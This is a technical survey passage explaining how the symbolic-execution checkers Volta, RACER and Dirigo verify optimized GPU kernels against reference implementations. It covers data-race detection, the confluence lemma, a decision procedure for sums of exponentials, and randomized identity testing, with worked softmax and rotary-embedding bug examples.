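Volta (Driscoll and colleagues), RACER (Vu and Tan) and Dirigo (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, 2026) recover the formula by symbolic execution, running the kernel's PTX on variables instead of numbers. They treat a single thread in much the same way but differ in how they handle many threads at once.

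### One thread, one instruction at a time

Before the run, the checker assigns a variable to every cell of every input tensor. Thread numbers, tensor sizes and pointers remain ordinary integers. Address calculations therefore produce concrete addresses, and only the values the thread loads from the input tensors are symbolic.

Vu and Tan illustrate this with a bug from the serving system vLLM. Rotary position embedding encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in the token's vector. The reference kernel pairs neighbours, so in a vector of four numbers it rotates 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The vLLM kernel used the convention of a different model family, which pairs 0 with 2 and 1 with 3. Let $x_{t,i}$ be number $i$ of token $t$, and let $c_0$ and $s_0$ be the cosine and sine for the first pair. The vLLM kernel computes its first output as follows:

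| PTX operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Load from the cosine table | $c_0$ |
| Load from the input | $x_{t,0}$ |
| Multiply | $c_0 x_{t,0}$ |
| Load from the sine table | $s_0$ |
| Load from the input, 8 bytes further on | $x_{t,2}$ |
| Multiply | $s_0 x_{t,2}$ |
| Subtract | $c_0 x_{t,0} - s_0 x_{t,2}$ |
| Store in the output | $\text{out}[t,0] = c_0 x_{t,0} - s_0 x_{t,2}$ |

In the reference kernel, the second input load is only 4 bytes after the first and returns $x_{t,1}$, so the output is $c_0 x_{t,0} - s_0 x_{t,1}$. Both kernels do the same arithmetic on values loaded from different addresses, and the formulas show this difference.

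The checker ignores rounding by treating each floating-point instruction as an exact operation on real numbers. Volta also assumes that converting between float32 and a shorter format leaves the value unchanged. But it tracks the width of each stored value and generally rejects a load of a different width, because half of a symbolic real number has no meaning.

The CUDA compiler replaces calls to functions such as `logf` with long sequences of bit operations and polynomial arithmetic. A checker that executed the sequence for `logf` literally would get a complicated approximation instead of $\log(x)$. RACER and Dirigo recognize these sequences in the PTX and substitute the function itself. Dirigo needs eleven patterns to cover the functions in its test set of nearly 7,000 programs. The substitution makes the formulas readable, but it removes the approximation's error from the model.

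### What must be fixed before the run

Volta must be able to work out every branch and memory address from the launch configuration and a thread's number. Driscoll and colleagues call a thread block that allows this a structured CTA. Its loops have known lengths, so each thread's run unrolls into a list of instructions without branches.

A kernel can still contain branches, as long as they don't depend on the contents of a tensor. Causal attention, in which a token may not use information from later tokens, skips the positions above the diagonal of a matrix. Whether a position lies above the diagonal depends only on its indices, so Volta can decide the branch during execution. A sorting kernel compares two tensor values to decide whether to swap them, so Volta rejects it. For the same reason, it rejects kernels that select the $k$ largest values, which some language models use to route tokens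 to expert subnetworks. Volta accepts taking the maximum of two values, because a kernel can do it without a branch and the formula contains a max.

Driscoll and colleagues support these restrictions with surveys of existing code. In one, 59.5 percent of 2,770 GPU programs had memory accesses that depended on neither data nor control flow. In another, the threads accessed the same memory addresses whatever the input in 52 of 76 programs from NVIDIA's CUDA development kit. The share is probably higher among neural-network kernels than among GPU programs in general, because the model fixes their tensor sizes. A verdict from Volta applies only to the launch configuration the user supplied, and a kernel that is correct for a vector of length 64 may fail at length 65.

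### Softmax on four threads

Driscoll and colleagues use a naive softmax kernel to show how threads combine. Four threads share one array, `buf`, in shared memory. Thread $t$ does the following:

1. Write $e^{x_t}$ to `buf[t]`.
2. Wait at the barrier.
3. Add up `buf[0]` to `buf[3]`, in that order.
4. Divide `buf[t]` by the sum and write the result to $y_t$.

Volta runs one thread until it reaches a barrier or exits, then moves on to the next. Thread 0 writes $e^{x_0}$ and stops at the barrier. Threads 1, 2 and 3 do the same with their own inputs. Now all four have arrived, so Volta releases them. Thread 0 reads the four cells and builds the sum

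$$D = ((e^{x_0} + e^{x_1}) + e^{x_2}) + e^{x_3},$$

then writes $y_0 = e^{x_0}/D$. The other threads produce $e^{x_1}/D$, $e^{x_2}/D$ and $e^{x_3}/D$.

The FlashAttention version of softmax does not use shared memory, because each thread reads all the inputs and keeps its own running maximum and sum. With $M_1 = \max(x_0, x_1)$, $M_2 = \max(M_1, x_2)$ and $M_3 = \max(M_2, x_3)$, Volta obtains $y_i = e^{x_i - M_3}/D'$, where

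$$D' = \big((e^{x_0-M_1} + e^{x_1-M_1})\,e^{M_1-M_2} + e^{x_2-M_2}\big)\,e^{M_2-M_3} + e^{x_3-M_3}.$$

The two formulas look quite different, and Volta needs a separate decision procedure to show that they are equal.

Suppose a programmer deletes the barrier from the naive kernel. Thread 0 now writes `buf[0]`, reads all four cells without waiting, and exits. Volta records that thread 0 has read `buf[1]`. When thread 1 then writes `buf[1]`, Volta finds that the two threads have not synchronized since the read and reports a data race.

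Volta would report a race even on a schedule where all four threads write their cells before any of them starts adding, which makes every sum correct. The race remains because thread 0 still reads a cell that thread 1 wrote, with no barrier between the write and the read.

### The record of who has synchronized

For every memory cell, Volta keeps two kinds of information. It stores the last thread that wrote the cell, with the set of threads that have not synchronized with the writer since. For each thread that has read the cell, it also stores the set of threads that have not synchronized with the reader since. Three rules use and update this record:

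- A thread may read a cell if it wrote the cell last or has since synchronized with the thread that did.
- A thread may write a cell if it could read it and has also synchronized with every other thread that read it.
- A read or write starts a new set that contains all threads in the block. When a group of threads passes a barrier, Volta removes the group's members from the sets that belong to readers and writers in the group.

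Volta keeps sets of threads, so it can handle barriers that cover only part of a block. Many fast kernels use such barriers, including every kernel that multiplies matrices on NVIDIA's tensor cores, hardware that a whole warp uses together. Suppose thread 0 in a block of 64 writes a cell, and then threads 0 to 31 pass a warp barrier. Thread 5 may now read the cell, but thread 40 may not until a barrier covers the whole block.

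Barriers can also cause a deadlock, in which threads wait for one another forever. Volta reports a deadlock if threads are still waiting and no barrier has all its participants. It treats two threads as stuck if each waits for a different group that includes both, even though some GPUs may let the threads continue in certain cases.

Driscoll and colleagues prove that Volta finds every data race in a structured block. They also state a theorem that every race Volta reports can really happen, but the published rules seem to violate the second theorem in one corner case. Suppose thread 0 writes a cell and then synchronizes with thread 1 at a barrier. Thread 1 then synchronizes with thread 2 at another barrier, and thread 2 reads the cell. The read always comes after the write, but it counts as a race under the rules because threads 0 and 2 never synchronized directly. This can happen only with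 barriers over overlapping parts of a warp, not with barriers over whole warps or blocks. The error is a false alarm, so it cannot make Volta accept a wrong kernel.

### Why one schedule is enough

Volta executes the threads in one fixed order, but the hardware may run them in a different one. After the barrier in the four-thread softmax, each thread has six steps left: initializing the sum, four additions and the final division. The four threads' steps can interleave in about 2.3 trillion ways, so trying them all is impractical even for this small kernel.

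The confluence lemma makes it unnecessary to check every thread schedule. Let a state consist of the contents of memory and registers, the synchronization record, and each thread's remaining instructions. By the lemma, if two partial runs from the same state $S$ reach $S_1$ and $S_2$, then some state $S'$ can be reached from both. A finished run has no steps left, so if $S_1$ and $S_2$ are both finished, both must equal $S'$, and the two schedules produced the same formulas.

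The lemma holds because steps by different threads can usually be swapped without changing the result, as when thread 0 adds two of its registers while thread 1 loads a value. The order matters when both steps access the same cell and at least one of them writes. Volta's record exposes this race in either order if no barrier separates the accesses, and the hardware cannot swap them if one does. Volta forbids branches and addresses that depend on tensor values because they could let a swap change which barriers or memory cells a thread reaches later.

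Driscoll and colleagues proved the lemma in Agda, a proof assistant that checks every step mechanically. The lemma covers errors as well as results, so if Volta's run ends in a deadlock, every run under the same rules does too. A further pen-and-paper proof shows that substituting numbers for the variables in the final formulas gives the same result as running the kernel on those numbers. Together, the two proofs let one symbolic run stand for all schedules and all real inputs. They apply to a small language with registers, shared memory and barriers, which Driscoll and colleagues designed to capture the relevant parts of PTX. Volta itself is a separate program written in Rust.

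### Rejecting a well-known tutorial

Mark Harris's widely cited NVIDIA tutorial on parallel reduction presents seven versions of a kernel that sums an array, each faster than the one before. Its code relies on an implicit synchronization that NVIDIA later withdrew. Driscoll and colleagues ran Volta on all seven versions, with a block of up to 128 threads adding 128 numbers.

Volta proved that versions 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to version 1. Their changes, such as fewer diverging branches, a better layout of shared memory and fewer idle threads, each made the kernel roughly twice as fast. From version 5 on, the code leaves out barriers because it assumes that the threads of a warp move in lockstep, so that a value one thread writes is ready when another executes its next instruction. Current GPUs may run these threads independently, so Volta rejected versions 5, 6 and 7 as racy, each in about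 a millisecond.

Driscoll and colleagues also tested Volta on five kernels from the molecular simulation library OpenMM and NVIDIA's training library Megatron-LM. The libraries' developers had already found and fixed a data race in each kernel. Volta reported the race in all five old versions and none in the repaired ones. The sample is small, but the races come from widely used code, and the results on the repaired versions show that Volta does not reject every kernel.

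Exact addresses also let Volta catch out-of-bounds reads. In a convolution kernel written by a language model, 64 threads read from a shared array with 48 cells, and the last 16 threads ignored the values they read. Volta raised an exception because 16 of the addresses lay outside the array. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, which looks for memory errors while a program runs, can miss such reads. The kernel ran without crashing and gave correct results on the three generations of GPU the researchers tried, but future GPUs may not tolerate the extra reads.

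Volta's main restriction is that it compares only the first thread block of each kernel. Driscoll and colleagues assume that all blocks behave alike and note that checking every block might take too much computation. In a tutorial on matrix multiplication, for example, Volta needed 30 to 45 seconds to execute the first block of the two kernels it was comparing. Each block there computes one 64 × 64 tile of a 4096 × 4096 matrix, which has 4,096 such tiles.

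Checking only the first block misses errors that appear only in later blocks. In the vector addition with 128 threads per block, for example, a forgotten comparison with the length causes wrong writes only in the eighth and last block. Checking the first block alone also cannot detect that two blocks write to the same cell of global memory.

### Thread numbers as variables

In Dirigo, Biberstein and colleagues treat the thread number and the block number as variables too, so a single symbolic run describes many threads. Their main example launches 8,192 blocks of 256 threads, or about 2.1 million threads. The kernel takes the minimum of a tensor over its channels and then adds up these minimums along the tensor's height of 64.

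Let $t$ be the thread number, $b$ the block number and $M$ the input tensor. After the first few instructions, the formula for a thread's value is roughly $\min_c M[b, c, t]$, where $c$ runs over the channels. The same formula holds for every thread that handles a row of the tensor.

The kernel branches on the thread number, sending threads with $t \ge 64$ down a different path because the tensor has only 64 rows. At this branch, Dirigo splits its run into two bundles, one for $t < 64$ and one for $t \ge 64$, and continues each separately. The bundles never merge again, so in principle their number could become very large. In the kernels that Biberstein and colleagues examined, the median was 3 bundles, and 90 percent had 15 or fewer. Symbolic execution took a median of 0.6 seconds per program.

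Barriers work differently when thread numbers are variables. Dirigo keeps writes to shared memory pending until every bundle has reached the barrier, then makes them visible. At that point an SMT solver checks whether any thread could have read a cell to which another thread had a pending write. In the softmax kernel without its barrier, for example, thread $t$ writes cell $t$ and reads cells 0 to 3. The solver only has to find two different threads whose accesses collide, such as thread 0 reading cell 1 and thread 1 writing it. A thread that reads its own write does not trigger an alarm.

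Direct exchanges within a warp need a formula with cases. One common instruction lets each thread read a register from the thread $k$ places further on, and a thread whose partner would lie outside the warp gets its own value back. If $\alpha_t$ is the value that thread $t$ holds, then after the exchange it has

$$\begin{cases}\alpha_{t+k} & \text{if } (t \bmod 32) + k < 32,\\ \alpha_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

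With $k = 16$, thread 3 receives the value of thread 19, while thread 20 keeps its own. When the threads of a warp belong to different bundles, Dirigo waits for all of them and adds a case for each bundle. If the partner has already exited, the received value is undefined. Dirigo reports a bug only if the undefined value affects a memory write, an address or a branch.

To obtain the formula for one output cell, Dirigo works out which thread wrote it. In the vector addition, thread $t$ of block $b$ writes element $t + 128b$, so element 300 comes from thread 44 of block 2. Substituting $t = 44$ and $b = 2$ into the general formula gives the formula for element 300. The kernels Biberstein and colleagues studied all had addresses simple enough for this. If a kernel's inputs came from an earlier kernel or a PyTorch operator, Dirigo repeats the process on that kernel or operator until the formula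 contains only the program's own inputs. It can therefore compare a kernel with a reference written in PyTorch, or compare a program that uses one kernel in place of two operators with a program that keeps the operators separate.

In the example with 2.1 million threads, this exposes a loop that stops one step too early. The reference adds up 64 minimums for each output, while the formula from the kernel contains only 32.

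Dirigo has much the same restriction as Volta, that branches and addresses must not depend on the data. It runs each program on a GPU to record the sequence of operators and kernel launches, then repeats the run with different tensors to check that the sequence stays the same. Its prototype also doesn't support some instructions, including the explicit warp barrier, which Volta handles.

### Whole grids and several launches

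Volta executes every thread of one block. RACER does this for every block and compares complete output tensors, so the two programs can divide the work differently. Vu and Tan give an example from FlagGems, a library of Triton operators. A kernel computes the gradient of the mean squared error and writes four output cells from its first block, while the reference writes one cell from each of four blocks. Volta cannot compare them because one block writes four cells in the kernel and only one in the reference. RACER matches the cells by their position in the output.

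RACER keeps the formulas in global memory from one kernel launch to the next, so it can check the split-K method of matrix multiplication. Inside a block, it runs each thread until the thread exits or reaches a synchronization point, and releases the waiting threads when all participants have arrived. It divides the run into epochs, the intervals between block-wide barriers, and reports conflicting accesses that are not ordered by any barrier. It checks separately for conflicts between blocks, which block-wide barriers cannot prevent.

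Asynchronous copies in production kernels need their own rule. These copies move data from global to shared memory in the background while the thread continues. The instruction that starts a copy does not guarantee that the data has arrived, so RACER makes the data available only at the matching wait or barrier. It stops the analysis if the kernel tries to use the data earlier.

Because atomic updates reach a cell in no fixed order, RACER collects them and combines them at the next barrier for shared memory, or at the end of the launch for global memory. This works for additions because the order of exact additions doesn't affect the total. It wouldn't work for a mixture of operations: if a cell holds 0, adding 5 and then taking the maximum with 3 gives 5, while the reverse order gives 8. RACER rejects kernels that mix operations in this way, use the old value an atomic instruction returns,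 or access the cell normally while updates are pending.

Uninitialized memory also gets variables, which helped Vu and Tan find a bug in Triton-distributed, a version of Triton for several GPUs. Each block of a reduction kernel adds its partial sum to an output cell that was never set to zero. The formula for the result is therefore $s + c$, where $s$ is the correct sum and $c$ is the cell's initial value. Tests often miss this bug because fresh memory tends to contain zeros. Volta could not find it because it does not support the atomic instruction the kernel uses.

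RACER's wider reach makes its checks slower and their results less certain. When Vu and Tan ran a sample of 38 kernels with one tensor dimension at four times its original size, symbolic execution took about 28 of the average check's 30 seconds. For atomics, asynchronous copies and multiple launches, they also give no counterpart to the confluence lemma. The argument for using a single schedule rests on the rules above, on RACER's refusal to continue when they do not apply, and on the rules being implemented correctly.

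### Checkers that prove only safety

Researchers had tools for finding races in a single kernel long before anyone compared the formulas of two kernels. GPUVerify, which Betts, Chong and colleagues published in 2012, tries to prove that a kernel has no data races and that the threads of a block never wait at different barriers. A race always involves two threads, so GPUVerify analyses two arbitrary threads that represent every pair, and one proof can cover any number of threads. However, GPUVerify doesn't track exactly what the remaining threads store in shared memory, so it can't produce a formula for a sum that all the threads contribute to.

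GPUVerify and many later tools split a kernel at its block-wide barriers and check each interval separately. Driscoll and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails when a kernel also synchronizes single warps, as kernels that use tensor cores do. FaialAA, a 2024 race checker by Liew, Cogumbreiro and Lange, has the same limitation. It can also raise false alarms when an address passes through memory. For example, if each thread stores its own number in a cell, reads it back and uses it as an index, FaialAA cannot prove that the indices are all different. Volta can, because it tracks the actual numbers. However, FaialAA accepts kernels with complicated branches and unknown array indices, which Volta rejects.

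More recent work addresses memory errors in model-serving systems. He, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Model2Kernel* that such errors can corrupt a model's weights or crash the service. According to Vu and Tan, who cite the tool under its newer name, M2K, it runs the model to find which arguments a kernel can receive, then checks memory safety while treating tensor sizes and thread numbers as variables. M2K can therefore cover many shapes and launch configurations at once, whereas Volta and RACER need a new run for each. *KernelArmor* (2026) aims for both memory and thread safety, using language-model agents that work with an existing verifier, VerCors.

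Proving that a kernel is safe does not prove that it computes the right function. The vLLM kernel for rotary embedding reads only valid addresses, and in Vu and Tan's setup each block has one thread that writes only its own token's outputs. The kernel therefore has no safety bug for a checker to report, although it rotates the wrong pairs.

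## Deciding whether two formulas are equal for all inputs

Symbolic execution produces two formulas for each output cell, one from the optimized kernel and one from the reference. The checker must then decide whether they are equal for every real input. The difficulty depends on the operations in the formulas.

Polynomials are the easy case, because two polynomials are equal for all inputs exactly when their coefficients match. Suppose one kernel computes $t = x + y$ and returns $t \cdot t$, and another returns $x^2 + 2xy + y^2$. Expanding $(x+y)^2$ gives the same coefficients, 1, 2 and 1, so the kernels are equivalent over the reals. A checker subtracts one formula from the other, expands the difference and looks for a nonzero coefficient.

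This is enough for sums, matrix products and convolutions, and a general SMT solver can also do it. Driscoll and colleagues gave Z3 one output cell from each of 18 such benchmarks, and it proved each one in 50 milliseconds or less. Because softmax contains exponentials, Z3 failed on attention, stopping without an answer after 3 seconds on one cell from each of three FlashAttention kernels. When the researchers added the rule $e^x e^y = e^{x+y}$, it ran for more than five minutes per cell and still found no answer.

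### A theorem for exponentials

Volta has its own decision procedure, which relies on a theorem about sums of the form

$$p_1(x)\,e^{h_1(x)} + p_2(x)\,e^{h_2(x)} + \dots + p_m(x)\,e^{h_m(x)},$$

where every $p_i$ and $h_i$ is a polynomial. If the exponents $h_i$ are all different and each is 0 at the origin, the sum is zero for all $x$ only if every $p_i$ is the zero polynomial. A checker can therefore collect the terms that have the same exponent and compare coefficients, much as it would for polynomials.

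The condition at the origin matters because $e^{x+1} - e \cdot e^x$ is zero everywhere even though its exponents, $x+1$ and $x$, differ. Moving the constant out of the exponent turns the first term into $e \cdot e^x$, so both terms have the exponent $x$ and their coefficients cancel.

The proof for one variable goes by induction on the number of terms. A single term $p_1(x)e^{h_1(x)}$ can be zero everywhere only if $p_1$ is, since an exponential is never 0. For $m$ terms, let $h_m$ be the exponent that grows fastest as $x$ goes to infinity. Dividing the equation by $e^{h_m(x)}$ and solving for the last polynomial gives

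$$p_m(x) = -\sum_{i<m} \frac{p_i(x)}{e^{d_i(x)}}, \qquad d_i = h_m - h_i.$$

Each difference $d_i$ goes to infinity. It can't be a constant, because the two exponents are different but agree at the origin. Exponentials grow faster than polynomials, so every term on the right goes to 0. Then $p_m(x)$ must go to 0 as well, and only the zero polynomial does that. This leaves $m-1$ terms, which the induction already covers. (The published proof picks the exponent with the largest leading coefficient, which would be $2x$ rather than $x^2$. The argument needs the fastest-growing one.)

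For several variables, Driscoll and colleagues set $x_1 = \alpha_1 y$, $x_2 = \alpha_2 y$ and so on, with random numbers $\alpha_i$. This restricts the formula to a random line through the origin. Different exponents remain different on almost every such line, so by the one-variable theorem each $p_i$ is zero on those lines. A polynomial that is zero on almost every line through the origin is zero everywhere.

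### Softmax with two inputs

The naive softmax kernel and FlashAttention's version compute their first output, for two inputs and $M = \max(x_0, x_1)$, as

$$\frac{e^{x_0}}{e^{x_0} + e^{x_1}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{x_0-M}}{e^{x_0-M} + e^{x_1-M}}.$$

The theorem is about sums, so Volta cross-multiplies the fractions and checks whether the difference is zero:

$$e^{x_0}\big(e^{x_0-M} + e^{x_1-M}\big) - e^{x_0-M}\big(e^{x_0} + e^{x_1}\big) = (1-1)\,e^{2x_0-M} + (1-1)\,e^{x_0+x_1-M} = 0.$$

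The two formulas agree for any value of $M$, because the calculation doesn't use the fact that $M$ is a maximum. The maximum is there only to keep the exponentials from overflowing.

The same method exposes a plausible mistake. FlashAttention's kernel reads the inputs one by one and has to rescale its running sum whenever the running maximum changes. After the first input, the running maximum is $x_0$ and the sum is $e^{x_0 - x_0} = 1$. If the programmer forgets to rescale, the final denominator is $1 + e^{x_1 - M}$. The difference is now $e^{x_0} - e^{2x_0 - M}$, whose two exponents don't match. For $x_0 = 0$ and $x_1 = 1$, the faulty kernel returns 0.18 instead of 0.27. But if $x_0$ is the larger input, then $M = x_0$ and the difference is 0, so a test that puts the largest number first would pass.

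### Where the theorem stops

Exponents must be polynomials, which rules out nested exponentials such as a softmax applied to the output of another softmax. Volta tries to simplify such expressions but may fail to recognize that two are equal.

The theorem doesn't cover maximums either. A checker could in principle consider separately the cases where $x_0$ is larger and where $x_1$ is larger. Volta instead puts maximums into a standard form, so that $\max(\max(x_0, x_1), x_2)$ and $\max(x_2, x_0, x_1)$ become the same expression, and then treats that expression as a variable. This works for softmax, but it would not be enough for an identity that depends on the definition of a maximum, such as $\max(x,y) + \min(x,y) = x + y$.

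Volta does not support square roots or trigonometric functions of tensor values. Reasoning about these functions involves conditions on their arguments (for example, $\sqrt{x^2}$ equals $x$ only when $x$ is nonnegative), and Volta's decision procedure cannot track such conditions. This excludes RMSNorm, a step in many language models that divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries.

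### A witness for the rotary embedding bug

RACER accepts a wider range of functions because it hands the difference to SymPy, a general computer algebra system, and tries other methods if SymPy gets stuck. Take the vLLM kernel that rotates the wrong pairs of numbers. Leaving out the token index, the formulas for its first output and for the reference differ by

$$(c_0 x_0 - s_0 x_2) - (c_0 x_0 - s_0 x_1) = s_0\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

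SymPy cannot reduce this difference to 0, but that doesn't prove the formulas differ, because computer algebra systems sometimes fail to simplify a complicated formula that equals zero. RACER therefore substitutes numbers. With $s_0 = 1$, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the difference is 1, so RACER returns this input as a witness that the formulas are not equal.

Rounding during the substitution could create a false witness, so RACER uses exact fractions. For exponentials, logarithms and square roots, it computes an interval guaranteed to contain the true value. It accepts a witness only if the interval for the difference excludes 0.

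RACER's model also treats the cosine and sine tables as independent inputs, so a witness could contain a pair that is not the cosine and sine of any angle. That doesn't matter here, because 1 is the sine of 90 degrees and any nonzero $s_0$ exposes the bug as long as $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.

If substitution finds no input on which the formulas differ, RACER uses Z3 to search for one. This helps when the formulas differ only at a single boundary value. Vu and Tan count such an input as a witness only after RACER has confirmed it with exact arithmetic. If Z3 shows that no such input exists, and its version of the formulas means the same as the originals, the cell is proved equal.

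### Testing at random points without rounding

Random inputs can also provide evidence that two formulas are equal, provided the arithmetic is exact. *Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches for faster versions of a tensor program, including new custom kernels. The system compares each candidate with the original by evaluating both on random inputs rather than deriving formulas. It uses whole numbers modulo a prime instead of floating-point numbers.

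For polynomials, random testing relies on the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. If a polynomial of degree $d$ is not zero everywhere and each input is drawn at random from a set of $N$ numbers, the probability that the result is 0 is at most $d/N$. For example, $(x+y)^2$ and $x^2 + y^2$ differ by $2xy$, which has degree 2, so with a million possible values for each input, a single test misses the difference with a probability of at most 2 in a million.

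*Identity Testing for Circuits with Exponentiation Gates* (Li and Wu, 2025) explains that floating-point numbers would make this test unreliable, because rounding can make equal programs look different or hide a real difference. Arithmetic modulo a prime $p$ has no rounding and still allows division, since every number other than 0 has an inverse.

Exponentials are harder because $e^x$ has no direct counterpart in arithmetic modulo a prime $p$. Li and Wu replace it with $a^x$ for a randomly chosen base $a$, and the replacement must still satisfy $a^{x+y} = a^x a^y$. This rule can fail if exponents are also taken modulo $p$. With $p = 7$ and $a = 2$, the exponent $4 + 5 = 9$ becomes 2, which gives $2^2 = 4$, but $2^4 \cdot 2^5 = 512$ leaves a remainder of 1. The rule holds if exponents are taken modulo 3, because $2^3 = 8$ leaves a remainder of 1 and the powers of 2 therefore repeat every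 three steps. In general, the method needs a second prime $q$ that divides $p - 1$, and a base $a$ whose powers repeat every $q$ steps.

Each input therefore gets two random numbers, one modulo $p$ for use outside exponents and one modulo $q$ for use inside them. In the softmax example, suppose the numbers used inside exponents are 1 for $x_0$, 2 for $x_1$ and 2 for $M$, which counts as one more input.

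- The naive formula gives $2^1/(2^1 + 2^2) = 2/6$. Modulo 7, dividing by 6 means multiplying by 6, because $6 \cdot 6 = 36$ leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 12, which is 5 modulo 7.
- In FlashAttention's formula, the exponent $1 - 2 = -1$ is 2 modulo 3, so the result is $2^2/(2^2 + 2^0) = 4/5$. Dividing by 5 means multiplying by 3, which again gives 12, or 5 modulo 7.

Real tests use much larger primes. Programs that are equal over the reals always pass, unless a division by 0 leaves the result undefined, in which case the test has to accept the pair without learning anything. Different programs can pass by chance. If their difference is a sum of $k$ exponential terms whose polynomials have degree at most $d$, the probability of this in one test is at most

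$$q^{-1/(k-1)} + O(dk^2/q).$$

The second part covers the chance that a coefficient or denominator is 0, or that two different exponents coincide. The first part covers an unlucky choice of $a$ and grows quickly with $k$. For $q$ near one billion, it is about 13 percent at 11 terms and 81 percent at 101 terms. At 101 terms, about 70 independent tests bring the probability below one in a million. For fractions such as softmax, the relevant number of terms can be as large as the square of the number in the numerator or denominator.

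Li and Wu suspect that the true error is much smaller. They conjecture, without proof, that the probability of one test missing a difference stays below a fixed constant however many terms there are, within a generous limit. Driscoll and colleagues object that the procedure "lacks provable soundness", which is fair in the strict sense because any random test can accept a wrong program. Still, the proved bound lets a user choose how small the error should be, at least when the number of terms is known. Li and Wu have no general limit on how large that number can become for a given program.

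The method covers addition, multiplication, division and exponentials, with at most one exponential on any path from an input to an output. An exponential needs its exponent modulo $q$ but produces a result only modulo $p$, so that result can't be used in the exponent of another exponential. Matrix products, convolutions and softmax attention all fit these limits, and Mirage, by Wu and colleagues, splits larger programs into parts that do. The test compares Mirage's own graph descriptions of the programs and doesn't examine the compiled kernel.

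### Thousands of output cells

Multiplying out can be slow, because a product of $n$ two-term sums can have $2^n$ terms. Neural-network kernels rarely multiply many sums together, so Driscoll and colleagues did not run into this problem. A large number of output cells is a more common problem. Vu and Tan report that a straightforward symbolic checker took more than ten minutes on a softmax kernel for a tensor of shape 4 × 64.

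Volta stores intermediate results to avoid repeating work. In its FlashAttention benchmarks, 64 output cells in the same row share softmax denominators, which Volta puts into standard form only once. The first cell takes about 6.4 seconds and the median cell about 0.09 seconds.

RACER goes further and reuses whole proofs. For example, a small matrix product has outputs $a_{00}b_{00} + a_{01}b_{10}$ and $a_{10}b_{00} + a_{11}b_{10}$, and the second is the first with row 0 of $A$ replaced by row 1. Suppose RACER has proved that the kernel and the reference agree on the first output. If the same replacement turns each program's formula for the first output into its formula for the second, the two programs also agree on the second output. RACER can check the replacement by comparing the formulas piece by piece, without any algebra.

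RACER guesses the replacement from the positions of the inputs that each output uses. For a matrix product, shifting those positions is enough. In a softmax over a row, all outputs use the same inputs, so RACER also tries swapping two inputs. Swapping $x_0$ and $x_1$ in the first output, $e^{x_0}/(e^{x_0} + e^{x_1})$, gives the second, because the denominator stays the same. If a guess is wrong, the comparison fails and RACER proves the cell separately.

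For one kernel from a linear-attention library, 16 proofs covered all 2,048 output cells and cut the total time from 205 to 17 seconds. With a tensor four times as large, 16 proofs were still enough and RACER finished in 71 seconds, while proving every cell separately exceeded the 600-second limit. The average gain was smaller, with the mean time across 40 equivalent kernels falling from 14.5 to 6.0 seconds. The two methods' results never conflicted on the 148 comparisons that both completed. Vu and Tan call the technique shape reduction, but TrainVerify's developers use that name for shrinking the tensors themselves.

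### One output cell, every input

Dirigo often checks only some output cells. For each one, it compares the two formulas for all inputs, whereas a differential test compares all output cells for one input. Biberstein and colleagues base this on their output-space hypothesis, that a bug which shows up for very few inputs usually affects many output cells.

Fixing the cell also makes the formula easier to solve. A single formula for the whole output tensor would contain many conditions on thread numbers and address calculations, which Z3 handles badly. Once the cell is fixed, these become constants, leaving only the arithmetic on tensor values.

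The kernel that adds up 32 minimums instead of 64 shows why this helps. The program passes the sum through GELU, an activation function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into nearly 0. On the benchmark's random inputs, the correct and incorrect sums are both so negative that GELU makes them almost equal. Biberstein and colleagues sampled 400,000 output cells, and the largest difference was 0.0005, below the test's tolerance of 0.01. The solver can choose positive inputs, for which the missing half of the sum clearly changes the output.

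Of 226 programs in which Dirigo's solver found a wrong result, 218 failed at the first cell it checked. In all but 13, every cell in a random sample was wrong. These figures support the hypothesis, but they come only from bugs that Dirigo found within a few minutes, so they probably underrepresent bugs confined to a few cells.

Dirigo chooses which cells to check so that it can find bugs that affect only a few of them. It starts with cells written by the first and last threads of the first and last blocks, then covers each group of threads that follows a different path through the code. In two programs where fewer than 1 percent of the cells were wrong, Dirigo found the bugs after checking 32 and 1,289 cells. When the researchers checked the cells in order instead, they had found neither bug after 668 and 9,083 cells.

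Passing at a few cells is some evidence that a kernel is correct, but only checking every cell gives a proof within Dirigo's model. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that checking every cell would take less than an hour on 40 processor threads for 58 percent of the programs in which they found no bug, and about seven years for the slowest.

### Exponentials and logarithms in compiled code

RACER and Dirigo can treat $\log(x)$ as a logarithm only because they recognize the compiled routine that approximates it. A typical routine for `logf` uses integer instructions to split $x$ into a power of 2 and a number near 1, evaluates a polynomial at that number, and adds a multiple of $\log 2$ to account for the power of 2. Other instructions handle special inputs such as 0 or infinity.

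RACER finds these routines with templates that match only if the polynomial's coefficients, the operations, the checks for special inputs and the flow of data between registers all agree. It then replaces the entire sequence with $\log(x)$ for positive $x$. Dirigo does the same before symbolic execution, which also removes branches. Compiled tanh, for example, chooses between two approximations based on the input's size, so without the replacement, a program with no data-dependent branches would appear to have one.

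When Dirigo compares a kernel with a PyTorch operator, the kernel's formula might contain $1/(1 + e^{-x})$ where the operator's formula contains only the name "sigmoid". Dirigo always rewrites both into the same form, because the two expressions are the same function.

Programmers sometimes replace a function with a cheaper approximation on purpose, and for these cases Dirigo has optional axioms, which are equations that the user chooses to accept. The main one equates two forms of GELU:

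$$\frac{x}{2}\Big(1 + \mathrm{erf}\big(x/\sqrt{2}\big)\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{x}{2}\Big(1 + \tanh\big(\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(x + 0.044715\,x^3)\big)\Big).$$

Here erf is the error function, and the second form only approximates the first. At $x = 1$ they give 0.84134 and 0.84119, a relative difference about 3,000 times the unit roundoff of float32. With the axiom on, Dirigo can therefore declare two programs equivalent even though their exact results differ. Another optional axiom equates the compiler's fast, less accurate versions of functions with the standard ones. Biberstein and colleagues left both on for most of their evaluation, so "correct" in their results usually means correct apart from these substitutions. A user who wants to detect a swap of one GELU for the other has to turn the first axiom off.

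### Equivalent, inequivalent or unknown

RACER declares two kernels inequivalent if it finds a witness for at least one output cell. It declares them equivalent if it has a proof for every output cell at the given launch configuration. Otherwise, the verdict is Unknown.

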